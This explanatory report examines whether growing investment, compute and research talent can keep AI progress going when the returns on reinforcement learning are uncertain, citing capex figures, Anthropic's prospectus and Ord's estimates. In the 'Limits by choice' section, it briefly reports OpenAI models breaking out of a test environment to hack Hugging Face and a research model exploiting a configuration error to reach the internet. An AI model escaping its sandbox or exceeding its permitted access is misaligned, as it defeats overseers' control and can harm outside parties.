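# Can money and research talent keep AI progress going if the returns on reinforcement learning are uncertain?

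## What is the argument from money and talent?

A large language model is a program that writes text and code and, given suitable tools, operates a computer. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable ones. Since 2024 these companies have improved their models largely by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. RL works best where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics with known answers. Nobody outside the companies knows how much additional RL will help, or how far it improves a model at work that no computer can check.

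A common argument is that uncertainty about the returns on reinforcement learning matters less than it seems, because capability progress (improvement in what the best models can do) will probably continue by one method or another. Companies are spending billions of dollars on the problem, and thousands of researchers are working on it, increasingly with help from the models themselves. People usually make this argument in a sentence or two and draw very different conclusions from it, so its steps need spelling out.

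### How developers make a model

Developers begin with pre-training. They take a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and have it predict the next piece of text throughout a very large body of text. A program compares each prediction with the real text and shifts the parameters slightly towards values that would have given a better prediction. Over trillions of pieces of text, the network picks up grammar, facts and a fair amount of common sense. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, first published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in 2025 and updated in October 2026, identifies extra computing power, above all in pre-training, as the biggest cause of the gain from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

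A pre-trained model continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers show its outputs to human raters and train it towards the ones they prefer. This method, RL from human feedback, turned text predictors into usable assistants.

In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program grades the model's work instead of a human rater. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, describes a typical case in which the model has to write a missing feature for a software project. The developer packages the project with tools for editing and running it, and with tests that pass only if the feature works. This package is called an RL environment. A thousand copies of the model then attempt the task, each in its own identical copy of the project. Suppose 30 of them produce code that passes the tests. The training program adjusts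 the model's parameters to make the reasoning and edits in those 30 attempts more likely, and those in the other 970 less likely. Then it moves to the next task.

Reinforcement learning (RL) works only if the model already succeeds sometimes, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. Before 2023, according to 80,000 Hours, chains of reasoning went wrong too early for the method to work. The score also carries little information, since an attempt may run to hundreds of pages and a pass or fail does not show which page contained the mistake. Rob Wiblin, who explained this in a January 2026 podcast episode for 80,000 Hours, cited an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that RL may extract a millionth as much information from each unit of computing power as pre-training does. The research group Epoch AI replied that the data behind the figure are thin and come from early models.

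After training, a developer can still get better answers by using more computing power each time the model answers, which is called inference scaling. The model can reason for longer, or try the same problem many times and submit the best attempt. OpenAI's o3 model scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of difficult reasoning puzzles, by making 1,024 attempts at each one. Unlike the one-time cost of training, the cost of inference scaling recurs with every question.

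### The generalisation problem

In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner says developers started with mathematics and code mainly because programs can grade the answers. When people must check every attempt, the model gets only as many attempts as the company can pay graders for, and harder tasks need scarcer graders. With automatic grading, the limit is computing power, which a rich company can buy.

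Toner also distinguishes between a question having a definite answer and an answer being easy to check, two properties that people often confuse. Whether a certain reaction will yield a certain substance has a definite answer, but finding it takes a laboratory. RLVR is better suited to writing a poem that must obey a list of formal constraints, because a program can check the constraints instantly even though there is no single right poem.

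Much paid work, such as managing a shop, has unclear goals, an enormous choice of actions, and results that arrive months later and have many causes. Such work is often called messy, and a developer cannot rerun it a thousand times from the same starting point. Whether RL can produce models that do it well depends on two questions Toner raises: where else, beyond mathematics and code, a computer can grade answers to hard problems, and how much improvement in the graded areas carries over to other tasks.

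If nearly every kind of work can be graded, developers can train on each in turn and need little spillover. If spillover is strong, they can keep training on code and mathematics and improve at other work with little extra training. Toner judged that at least one of the two, grading or spillover, had to go quite well for rapid progress to last. The generalisation problem is how to get this spillover, so that skill learned on trained tasks carries over to untrained ones, especially those that are hard to score.

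Outsiders cannot easily tell why RL has worked on a new kind of task. OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, earned strong reviews in 2025, and OpenAI disclosed that it had used RL on browsing tasks made for the purpose. Toner could not say whether OpenAI had found a way to grade browsing on a large scale, or whether a little extra training had been enough because the underlying model already reasoned well. More than a year later, it was still unclear how much gains in reasoning carry over to other tasks. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, Wiblin described outsiders as "incredibly in the dark" about this and added that the companies may know more than they publish.

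### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument from money and talent runs as follows.

1. The returns on RL, meaning the capability gained for each further multiple of computing power or money spent on it, are uncertain, partly because nobody has solved the generalisation problem.
2. Companies are directing very large resources at that difficulty: money, computing power, researchers and ever more capable models.
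3. Resources of this kind have bought capability progress before, including at times when the leading method was running out.
4. Nobody knows of a barrier that such resources could not pass.
5. So capability progress will probably continue.

This argument is inductive, so all four premises could be true and progress could still stop. It also leaves open which method will produce the progress. That is a good part of its appeal, since a person can accept it without any view on how the generalisation problem will be solved.

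80,000 Hours gives the clearest recent statement of the argument, which is that as long as computing power and research talent keep rising, "we should expect researchers to keep finding new drivers" of progress. Researchers can see when a method is reaching diminishing returns, and they start looking for its successor before it stops producing gains. 80,000 Hours estimates that new drivers arrive every year or two, and that deeper advances, such as the network design behind today's models, arrive about once a decade. To support the premise about barriers, it points out that people learn messy jobs with a few decades of practice, so a machine should be able to in principle. This shows that machines could learn such jobs, but not when that might happen or how much it would cost.

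Wiblin's January version is more tentative. He spent most of an 80,000 Hours episode explaining why progress might slow, but then doubted his own reasoning because AI companies push each method until the returns fall and then "they find something else to scale up". They had done so with pre-training, with human feedback, and with RL and inference scaling for reasoning. He said "the fundamental unknown" was whether they would manage it a fourth or fifth time. In February, after a run of impressive releases, he added that, as far as anyone could tell, the companies had not found a new thing to scale, and many small improvements had probably compounded. If that is right, progress can continue even if companies don't keep finding major new methods to scale.

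Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, relies more on money than on ingenuity in his argument. In an interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), he said that clever techniques matter little compared with computing power, plenty of varied data and a training objective that can make use of both. He recalled that early language models trained on narrow collections of text generalised badly, while GPT-2 generalised because OpenAI had trained it on a broad sample of the internet. He expects RL to generalise in the same way as developers move from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks: "The goal is not to teach the model every possible skill". He said that gains from training on checkable tasks already carried over substantially to tasks whose results can't be checked. Outsiders cannot verify this while the companies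 keep their training results private, and as the head of a company that sells models, he has an interest in believing it. The one basic doubt he admitted was about uncheckable tasks, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

These versions of the argument would fail in different circumstances. Amodei's fails if RL on a broad range of tasks does not generalise, but the 80,000 Hours version still holds as long as researchers find another way to make progress. A shortage of good ideas would weaken Amodei's version less than the 80,000 Hours one.

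### Three conclusions

"Progress will continue" can mean just that next year's best models will do some things this year's cannot, and very little has to go right for that to happen. Even Patel, who doubts that RLVR will lead to general intelligence, expects models to become good at using ordinary software once developers can cheaply build replicas of websites and applications for them to train on.

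A stronger reading is that progress will continue at its present pace, so small gains would count as failure. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) makes a forecast about pace. Its author had expected progress in 2026 to be a little slower than in 2025, but came to expect it to be a good deal faster. Keeping up the present pace takes ever more resources, because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. 80,000 Hours expects the growth in resources to run into limits around 2030. It also points out that RL has gone from a tiny share of training computing power in 2024 to more than half, so the computing power used for RL can now grow only about as fast as the total.

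The strongest version of the argument predicts when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. 80,000 Hours defines AGI as a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than people. It assigns a probability of roughly 40% to AI with transformative effects within the next few years, 30% to a slower route that arrives before 2036, and 30% to everything else. It acknowledges that these estimates can change by 25 percentage points from one day to the next.

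Progress could keep its pace for years without bringing that date any nearer if it came mostly on tasks whose results can be checked. 80,000 Hours says the best case against its own forecast is this scenario, in which models become superhuman at well-defined tasks but stay poor at messy ones. For example, suppose coding takes half of a software engineer's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The engineer's work now takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the time it used to, so output rises by a factor of about 1.8. Even if coding became instantaneous, output would only double, because deciding what to build and coordinating with colleagues would still take as long as before.

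The argument from money and talent supports the modest conclusion well. It supports the pace conclusion only if the resources keep growing fast enough. It supports a date for AGI only if those resources are also enough to solve the generalisation problem or to pay for separate training on nearly every kind of work. People who cite last year's gains in mathematics as a reason to expect AGI by 2030 overlook both conditions.

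### Where the objections strike

Critics dispute every premise of the argument. Ord and Amodei both reject the claim that the returns on RL are uncertain. Ord thinks they are demonstrably poor, while Amodei sees the same steady gains from RL as from pre-training.

One objection to the premise about resources is that the money is going to the wrong place. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel objects that companies are paying to build skills into models one at a time, which would be unnecessary if the models learned as people do. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* argues that scaling RL means doing more of what current methods already do, "not unlocking complex new domains", which still requires major discoveries. But some money does go to alternatives. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* covers researchers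 pursuing different designs, including world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings behave.

Critics dispute the premise that no barrier is known and suggest possible ones. One is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose old skills as it learns new ones, which Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes as notoriously hard to solve and possibly worse in larger models. Another is poor generalisation. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", according to TeamDay's *Ilya Sutskever on Why Models Still Can't Generalize Like Humans*. Both problems are unsolved, but neither critic has shown that money and researchers cannot solve them. The premise still stands, but it is a weak one, because progress could take a very long time even if no barrier is known.

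The objection to the premise about past success, and to the whole inference, came up in a forum discussion beneath an essay by Ord. One commenter compared the difficulty with RL to the Manhattan Project, where the science was known and the United States paid for several engineering routes at once until some of them worked. The commenter contrasted this with fusion power, which decades of investment have not delivered. Another commenter, Yarrow, answered that nobody can tell in advance which kind of problem RL is. Past progress came chiefly from more data and computing power. If those sources of progress are running out, extending the trend means assuming that new ones will turn up on time. Yarrow agreed that it is better to have more money and researchers, but denied that anyone can say how much money or how many researchers would be enough.

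That last point is the hardest to answer. The claim that more money and talent are better supports only the modest conclusion. Anyone who argues that the present pace will continue, let alone predicts a date, needs figures for how fast these resources are growing and how much progress a given increase has produced.

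## How much money, computing power and talent is going in, and can it keep growing?

The largest sums in AI go into data centres, the buildings full of chips on which models train and run. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are the four biggest operators. Their capital spending, which covers buildings and long-lasting equipment, passed $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the increase on a year earlier at 84%. In that quarter alone, the four firms spent more than four-fifths of what they had spent in all of 2024. In October they expected to spend $720–740 billion over the full year, up from the roughly $640 billion they had planned in January.

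Other counts differ slightly depending on what they include. The Financial Times counts $207 billion for the same four firms, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Its figure for Amazon is lower and seems to leave out some leased equipment. PYMNTS, in *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, adds the software company Oracle and gets $230.4 billion, more than double the year before.

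Anthropic rents most of its computing power, much of it from these firms, and outsiders had to guess what it paid until October, when it published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that a company must publish before it sells shares to the American public. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, and made its first quarterly operating profit between April and June. It also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge that reflects its rising valuation. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* uses the same document to calculate how Anthropic split its computing power between customers and research.

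Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter was $16.8 billion, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz considered growth of 45% in three months a disappointment. OpenAI has postponed its listing until next year and has published no comparable accounts. In July, Wiblin said the two companies were on track to earn a combined total of more than $200 billion a year by the end of 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $67 billion a year. To reach $200 billion, OpenAI would have to earn about twice as much as Anthropic, or Anthropic's revenue would have to grow very steeply in the fourth quarter.

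Data on talent is much weaker. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*, an anonymous web digest, puts Anthropic's staff at roughly 5,000 in June 2026. That is weak evidence, and the total includes salespeople, lawyers and administrators as well as researchers. A plausible guess is that the leading companies together employ thousands of researchers.

| Input | Latest figure | Change | Period | Source |
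|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | Over $210 billion | Up 84% in a year | Third quarter of 2026 | Fitzgerald |
| The same firms' plans for the year | $720–740 billion | About $640 billion in January | October 2026 | Fitzgerald |
| Anthropic's revenue | $16.8 billion | Up 45% in a quarter | Third quarter of 2026 | Mowshowitz |
| Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure | $8.95 billion | 3.8 times a year earlier | First half of 2026 | Tom's Hardware |
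| Part of it for training, research and internal use | At least $5.93 billion (estimate) | About 5 times a year earlier | First half of 2026 | Tom's Hardware |
| World computing capacity for AI | No total given | Tripling every year | July 2026 | Wiblin |
| Anthropic's staff, all roles | Roughly 5,000 (weak source) | Not known | June 2026 | Mentat |

Epoch AI estimates that the world's computing capacity doubles every seven months. That is growth of about 3.3 times a year, close to the tripling Wiblin gives. Capacity can grow faster than spending because newer chips do more computing per dollar.

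### How much of the money reaches research

Capital spending is a poor measure of the effort going into the generalisation problem. The data centres it pays for also run search engines, advertising, online shops and other companies' software, and those that run AI models are used much of the time to answer customers' requests. Amazon expects to put most of this year's $220 billion in capital spending into AWS, its cloud computing business.

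Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used most of its computing budget for research and experiments, and less for serving users or for the final training runs of the models it released. Tom's Hardware estimated from Anthropic's accounts that in the first half of 2026 at most 27% of the company's computing bill went on serving paying customers, about 7% on free access, and at least 66% on training, research and running its model, Claude, inside the company. That last share was up from at least 51% a year earlier, even as revenue multiplied.

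Part of this split is the outlet's own estimate, and "internal use" must include employees' routine use of Claude. But Anthropic says customers have consistently wanted more computing power than it had available, so it could have sold some of the roughly two-thirds of its capacity that it kept for research and internal use. This is good evidence that companies are directing very large resources at improving their models.

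The $700 billion that the four large firms will spend on buildings and equipment in 2026 is less informative about the generalisation problem in particular. Anthropic's $5.93 billion for six months of computing amounts to about $12 billion a year, which is under 2% of that sum. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic is paying for a year's use of computers, while the four firms are buying computers that will run for many years. Even so, $700 billion overstates the effort going into better models many times over.

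The $12 billion covers pre-training, RL on mathematics and code, and safety research, as well as any search for methods that generalise better. RL environments and expert data cost extra. Anthropic does not disclose how it divides computing power between these uses, and outsiders could not easily separate them. Training on a wider range of tasks is an attempt to improve generalisation if Amodei is right about how generalisation arises, but if Patel is right, it only adds skills that will not carry over to other tasks. Anthropic therefore spends somewhere between a small sum and $12 billion a year on the generalisation problem, and the figure depends partly on which of them is right.

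### Bets on other methods

Some investors are investing billions of dollars in companies that pursue different designs, according to Transformer. If these companies had raised $10 billion in total, that would equal about 1.4% of the four large firms' capital spending for 2026, and it would have to last several years.

This is a more valuable hedge than its size suggests, because a new design begins with a few researchers and small experiments. It needs a large data centre only once it has shown promise, and by then the data centres will exist. The chips that train today's language models can train many other kinds of neural network, so a company that found a better method could use much of its existing capacity for it. Spending on data centres is therefore a bet on neural networks that need a lot of computing power, and only partly a bet on RL.

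The hedge has two weaknesses. First, young companies have to rent chips in a market where large buyers have reserved capacity years ahead, and rents are rising. Wiblin says that the cost of a given amount of computing power fell by about 30% a year over the past decade, but that the rent for an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose by 50% between December 2025 and July 2026. Second, a breakthrough could require a different kind of hardware, which would make today's data centres much less useful.

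### Can revenue repay the spending?

Investors will keep supplying money only if they expect to get it back. Wiblin's rule of thumb is that if the industry spends about $600 billion a year on data centres, it must earn about $600 billion a year from them, because the chips do not last. According to Google figures quoted by Fitzgerald, about 65% of the company's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking, which generally last six years. The other 35% went on data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years.

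We apply that split to $730 billion, the middle of the four firms' range for 2026, and assume that the data centres last 20 years on average.

- Servers and networking cost 0.65 × $730 billion = $475 billion, or about $79 billion for each of six years.
- Data centres cost 0.35 × $730 billion = $255 billion, or about $13 billion for each of 20 years.

The 2026 purchases alone therefore cost about $92 billion a year, and next year's purchases will add to that. If the firms spent $730 billion every year, the annual cost after six years would be $475 billion for servers plus 6 × $13 billion for data centres, or about $550 billion. That excludes electricity, staff, interest and profit, so Wiblin's figure is, if anything, a little low at the present rate of spending.

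The spending is easier to sustain because part of the equipment serves search, advertising and shopping, which already pay for themselves. Chips may also last longer than companies assume in their accounts. Wiblin notes that many are still running at full capacity six to eight years after they were made. If servers lasted eight years instead of six, their cost per year of use would fall by a quarter.

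If OpenAI and Anthropic reach a combined $200 billion a year by the end of 2026, their revenue would still have to triple to reach $600 billion. That would take nine months at Anthropic's third-quarter pace of 45% every three months, or about 19 months if revenue doubled each year. But the target is also rising. Bank of America estimates that the largest data-centre companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Revenue that started at $200 billion and doubled every year would not match that sum until the middle of 2029.

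Some of this money can be counted twice. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, and together with Microsoft they sell it computing power. When Anthropic pays Amazon, Amazon records revenue, but no new money has entered the industry. Only what households and other businesses pay for AI can repay the total investment. Business spending looks firm for now. PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies between May and July 2026, and none planned to cut their AI budget, though many expected to wait years for a payoff.

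Anthropic faces the same problem on a smaller scale. Its business of selling answers is healthy, since serving customers costs about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, but its orders from suppliers are large compared with that revenue. Tom's Hardware adds up the deals named in the prospectus to roughly $800 billion. It estimates that the five largest would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, about one and a half times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace.

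Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, before its shares began trading on November 19 in an offering that raised $81.3 billion. Together these sums would cover about two years of such payments, although some of the proceeds went to existing shareholders who were selling. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* adds that some of the agreements are conditional, so the final bill could be lower. Anthropic can also leave its deal with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, at 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027, but most of its other contracts bind it for years. If revenue stalled, Anthropic would have to raise more money or give up computing power, and the $12 billion a year for training, research and internal use would be the obvious place to save.

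### Who pays until then

Until 2026, the large firms could pay for data centres with cash from their existing businesses, but that cash now barely covers their investment. In the first nine months of 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft generated $498 billion from their operations and spent $496.7 billion on property and equipment, according to the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. They had $144 billion left over in the same period a year earlier. Since then, investment has risen by 93% and operating cash by 24%.

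These two growth rates cannot both continue for long. If they continued to 2028, the four firms would spend about $2.7 trillion that year while their operations produced about $1 trillion. Lenders and shareholders would have to supply the remaining $1.7 trillion. By comparison, the same four firms and Oracle borrowed $218 billion through investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24. Either AI revenue must grow much faster or spending must grow more slowly. Bank of America's estimate for 2027 implies slower spending growth than this year's, but still leaves the companies about $163 billion short of cash.

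Investors have begun to object to the spending. Finance.ua reports that the large technology firms lost nearly $900 billion in market value after their third-quarter results. In November, 52% of fund managers surveyed by Bank of America expected at least one of the large data-centre companies to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to increase it. Google and Meta have stopped buying back their own shares, on which they had spent more than $66 billion in the first nine months of 2025. That freed a useful sum, but they can't free more in the same way.

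A sharp fall in spending in 2027 still looks unlikely, because the companies have already signed contracts for much of it. At the end of September, Google alone had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, along with $152 billion in leases that had yet to begin and other obligations. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" next year, and Google expects a significant increase. Newer entrants are adding to the total. SpaceX, which went public in June, plans to invest $278 billion in its Colossus data centres in 2027, compared with $88.1 billion of investment this year. Fitzgerald thinks the four large firms will probably spend a trillion dollars between them. Companies can renegotiate contracts and delay projects, but that takes time, and they have already ordered much of the equipment for next year's models.

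### Why 2028 to 2032 may be different

So far the AI industry has grown quickly by taking chips, electricity and technical staff away from other uses. In the January episode of its podcast, 80,000 Hours argued that this can't go on much beyond 2032. At current growth rates, AI will by then take up a huge fraction of the world's chips, electricity and technical workers, leaving little to divert from other uses. Further growth would depend on building more chip factories and making better chips.

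A rough calculation shows why the limit arrives so soon. According to Wiblin, the number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only about 20% a year because they are extraordinarily complex. Suppose better designs give 1.4 times as much computing power each year for the same manufacturing effort, which is roughly what the old 30% yearly fall in cost would imply. Together, these multiply output by 1.2 × 1.4, or about 1.7, each year. Computing capacity for AI is tripling each year, so the remaining factor of about 1.75 has to come from AI taking a larger share of all advanced chips.

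If AI took 20% of advanced chip production today, growth at that rate would use up the whole supply in about three years. It would take about four years from a starting share of 10%, and less than two from 40%. These starting shares are illustrative, but the answer does not depend on them very much. After that, capacity would still grow 1.7-fold a year, which is fast for most industries but much slower than tripling.

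AI chips need special high-speed memory and data centres need power, but new memory factories and power stations also take years to build. Google has signed multi-year agreements for energy as well as equipment. Microsoft has already cut its expected capital spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. The cut is small, but it shows that supply delays can hold back spending even when a company has the money.

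The supply of skilled people is even harder to increase. High pay can draw physicists and software engineers into AI within months, but training new ones takes years. Once the best candidates have moved, a larger research budget mostly raises salaries. AI systems might ease this limit by doing part of the research, a possibility 80,000 Hours leaves open in its argument.

Financing could become difficult in the same period. 80,000 Hours suggests that the next step up might be a single model costing $1 trillion or even $10 trillion to train. According to its accounts, Anthropic spends $12 billion a year on computing power for training, research and internal use, about five times as much as a year ago. If that growth continued, its annual spending would rise to $60 billion, then $300 billion, then $1.5 trillion around 2029. No company is likely to raise that much unless AI has by then begun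 to replace human labour on a large scale, or investors at least believe it soon will.

The dates are uncertain. High rents give manufacturers a reason to expand faster than 20% a year, although the machines they need come from an industry that cannot grow quickly. If spending slowed in 2027, AI would take longer to use up the spare capacity, and the limit would come later, after a period of slower growth. In either case, anyone who expects inputs to keep growing at today's rate into the 2030s needs a source of chips and money that nobody has yet identified. 80,000 Hours still thinks that even if AGI had not come by 2032, it would almost certainly arrive eventually, through what the episode calls "a slower grind".

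### Limits by choice

In 2026 developers also began to hold back training themselves. OpenAI did so after its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company had stopped some training for two weeks and that its largest planned RL runs were still on hold. OpenAI said that month that its stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It restarted the largest run on August 28, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

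Both of OpenAI's pauses have ended. The second began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments and fixed the weaknesses they found. Training resumed on October 1 (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The pause lasted 11 days by the company's count (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

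On November 30, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei announced that the company would delay pre-training its next model from November until at least January. He said Anthropic wanted to improve the model's security and alignment first, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) also describes an experimental rule for later models. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable ones.

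The delay affects people as well as computers. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller research projects continue, which makes up for some of the lost time. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on security by January.

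These limits are small compared with a year's work. OpenAI's two general pauses add up to 25 days, and some research continued during the first. Anthropic's delay is at least six weeks for one model. If Anthropic trained four frontier models a year, the waiting rule would keep its researchers on the previous model for 56 days a year. The pauses have not visibly reduced the flow of money either. In late October, a month after OpenAI's second pause, the large firms confirmed their spending plans, except for one cut caused by late deliveries.

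Competition makes longer voluntary pauses hard to sustain. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace on September 12. Yet Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's October prospectus that the company would not slow down on its own beyond admitting outside evaluators. Anthropic announced a delay five weeks later, so he was too pessimistic about short pauses, but a six-week pause doesn't show that a company would stop for a year. OpenAI acknowledged that its September pause had hurt it competitively, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, and called for common standards so that careful companies do not fall behind.

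A law could bind all AI developers at once. Amodei wants mandatory tests before both training and release, and a regulator that can ban the release of models found to be too dangerous. OpenAI's leaders propose limits on how far an AI system may surpass human intelligence, with safeguards in place before each further step. Under such rules, capability progress could slow by design while money and talent kept growing, regardless of the returns on RL.

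## What does more reinforcement learning buy?

In the few training curves that AI companies have published, a tenfold increase in RL raises a model's scores about half as much as making its reasoning ten times longer. Toby Ord concluded from those curves in late 2025 that the gains from RL that took little compute were almost over. His critics mostly accept his reading of the curves but think better methods have since improved the returns.

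### One score for a whole attempt

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Pre-training corrects the model a little at every token, whereas reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives one score for a whole attempt.

Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares how much information a model gets from pre-training and from reinforcement learning. It measures information in bits, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. A model with no idea which of 100,000 possible tokens comes next learns about 16 bits from seeing the right one. A partly trained model can already guess much of the answer, so for most of pre-training it learns closer to 3 bits per token. In reinforcement learning, a pass or fail result gives the model at most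 1 bit, however long the attempt was.

Suppose an attempt runs to 10,000 tokens, which is Ord's rough figure for the first reasoning models.

- Pre-training on 10,000 tokens offers 10,000 × 3 = 30,000 bits.
- RL on one attempt of 10,000 tokens offers at most 1 bit.

A software task that takes a person an hour or two might need a million tokens, which would make the ratio three million to one. The figure of a millionth that Wiblin cited comes from this comparison.

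An attempt conveys less than one bit on average unless the model succeeds exactly half the time, because the result is otherwise partly predictable. If the success rate is p, the average is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. In Patel's example, where 30 attempts in 1,000 pass, that is 0.19 bits. At one success in 1,000, it is about 0.01. An essay on Patel's website, *bits per sample*, therefore multiplies the number of attempts per unit of computing power by the information in each attempt, and concludes that both are low for RL during most of training.

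All these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and some bits are more useful than others. The exact wording of a hasty internet comment contains plenty of information no user will ever need, while a score always bears on the task. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) develops this point. If a model makes k attempts at a problem and each passes or fails, it gets at most k bits of useful information, but RL separates them cleanly from the noise. A model that imitates worked solutions has to absorb many bits that are irrelevant to getting the answer right. The gap in usefulness is therefore smaller than the millionfold gap in information; otherwise RL could hardly have worked as well as it has. Ord guesses that RL teaches the trained tasks in depth and little else.

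Researchers can also get more information from each attempt, for example by giving marks for partial success. In *SRPO* (2026), the model reflects on its attempt, and a copy that is given the reflection then acts as a teacher for every token. According to the paper, methods of this family match ordinary RL in 10 to 100 times fewer training steps. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) matched the results of 200,000 human ratings with fewer than 20,000. That was RL from human feedback, and it reduced the raters' work, so we can infer little from it about computing power in RLVR. But it shows how much a better method can change the returns on one kind of RL within the same company and on the same models.

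The low information from RL does not by itself explain why returns diminish. If RL needed 10,000 times as much computing power as pre-training for every gain, its curve would start later, but each further tenfold increase would help just as much. The slope is worse only if RL becomes less efficient as training goes on, as it would if attempts got longer. If attempts lengthen in proportion to the number of training steps so far, a hundredfold increase in computing power allows only ten times as many steps, because each step uses ten times as much. Attempts have become longer. The first version of DeepSeek's R1 model used about 12,000 tokens on a competition problem, and the version released in May 2025 used about 23,000.

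### Ord's estimate from the o1 charts

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 with two charts of its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students. One chart shows how accuracy changed with more RL, and the other shows how it changed with more thinking time. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord reads both as covering a hundredfold increase in computing power, which a later version of the charts with labelled axes confirms. A hundred times more thinking raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

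How much RL it would take to get from 20% to 80% depends on how the curve continues outside the range OpenAI plotted.

- If the score rises in a straight line, RL adds 33 points per hundredfold increase, or 16.5 per tenfold increase. A gain of 60 points takes 60 ÷ 16.5 = 3.6 tenfold increases, which is about 4,000 times more RL.
- If the odds of a correct answer rise by a constant factor, the RL chart takes them from 1:2 to 2:1, a factor of 4. Going from 20% to 80% takes them from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, or 4 × 4. That requires two hundredfold increases, or 10,000 times more RL.

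The second calculation, in log-odds, makes more sense for a score that must stay between 0% and 100%, and it gives Ord's figure of 10,000. But small errors in reading the chart matter as much as the choice of method. If the true RL scores were 30% and 70%, the log-odds answer would drop to about 1,900.

Ord checks the estimate against a chart from the April 2025 launch of o3, OpenAI's next major reasoning model. In it, RL grows 10,000-fold across the training of o1 and o3, while accuracy on another version of AIME rises from about 26% to 88%. He takes this as rough confirmation. The same two calculations on these figures give about 7,400 with a straight line and 4,500 in log-odds, so "several thousand" is a safer summary than 10,000, though the chart supports the general size of the estimate.

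His rule of thumb is that ten times more RL improves a model's score about as much as three times more thinking. This fits the comparison between o1 and o3, since o3 had about ten times as much RL and o1 needs about three times as many tokens to reach the same score. GPT-5 beats o3 by a similar margin on two other benchmarks, but this is weaker support for the rule. It fits only if GPT-5 had another tenfold increase in RL, and outsiders don't know whether it did.

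Ord also compares RL with pre-training, but this estimate is much less certain. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pre-training. Two older studies suggest that 100 times more training improves performance as much as 1,000 times more inference. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, so a step of that size would take 1,000,000 times more RL. One of the two studies used board games, and the result is very sensitive to the ratio between RL and inference. If RL needed 1.5 times as many tenfold increases rather than twice as many, the step would take about 30,000 times more RL.

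### When RL stops being cheap

Scaling up RL has been worthwhile despite these returns because it started with so little computing power. The table shows increasing amounts of RL computing power relative to pre-training, which is set to 1, as Ord does.

| RL | Pre-training and RL together | Increase in the total from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | n/a |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
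| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
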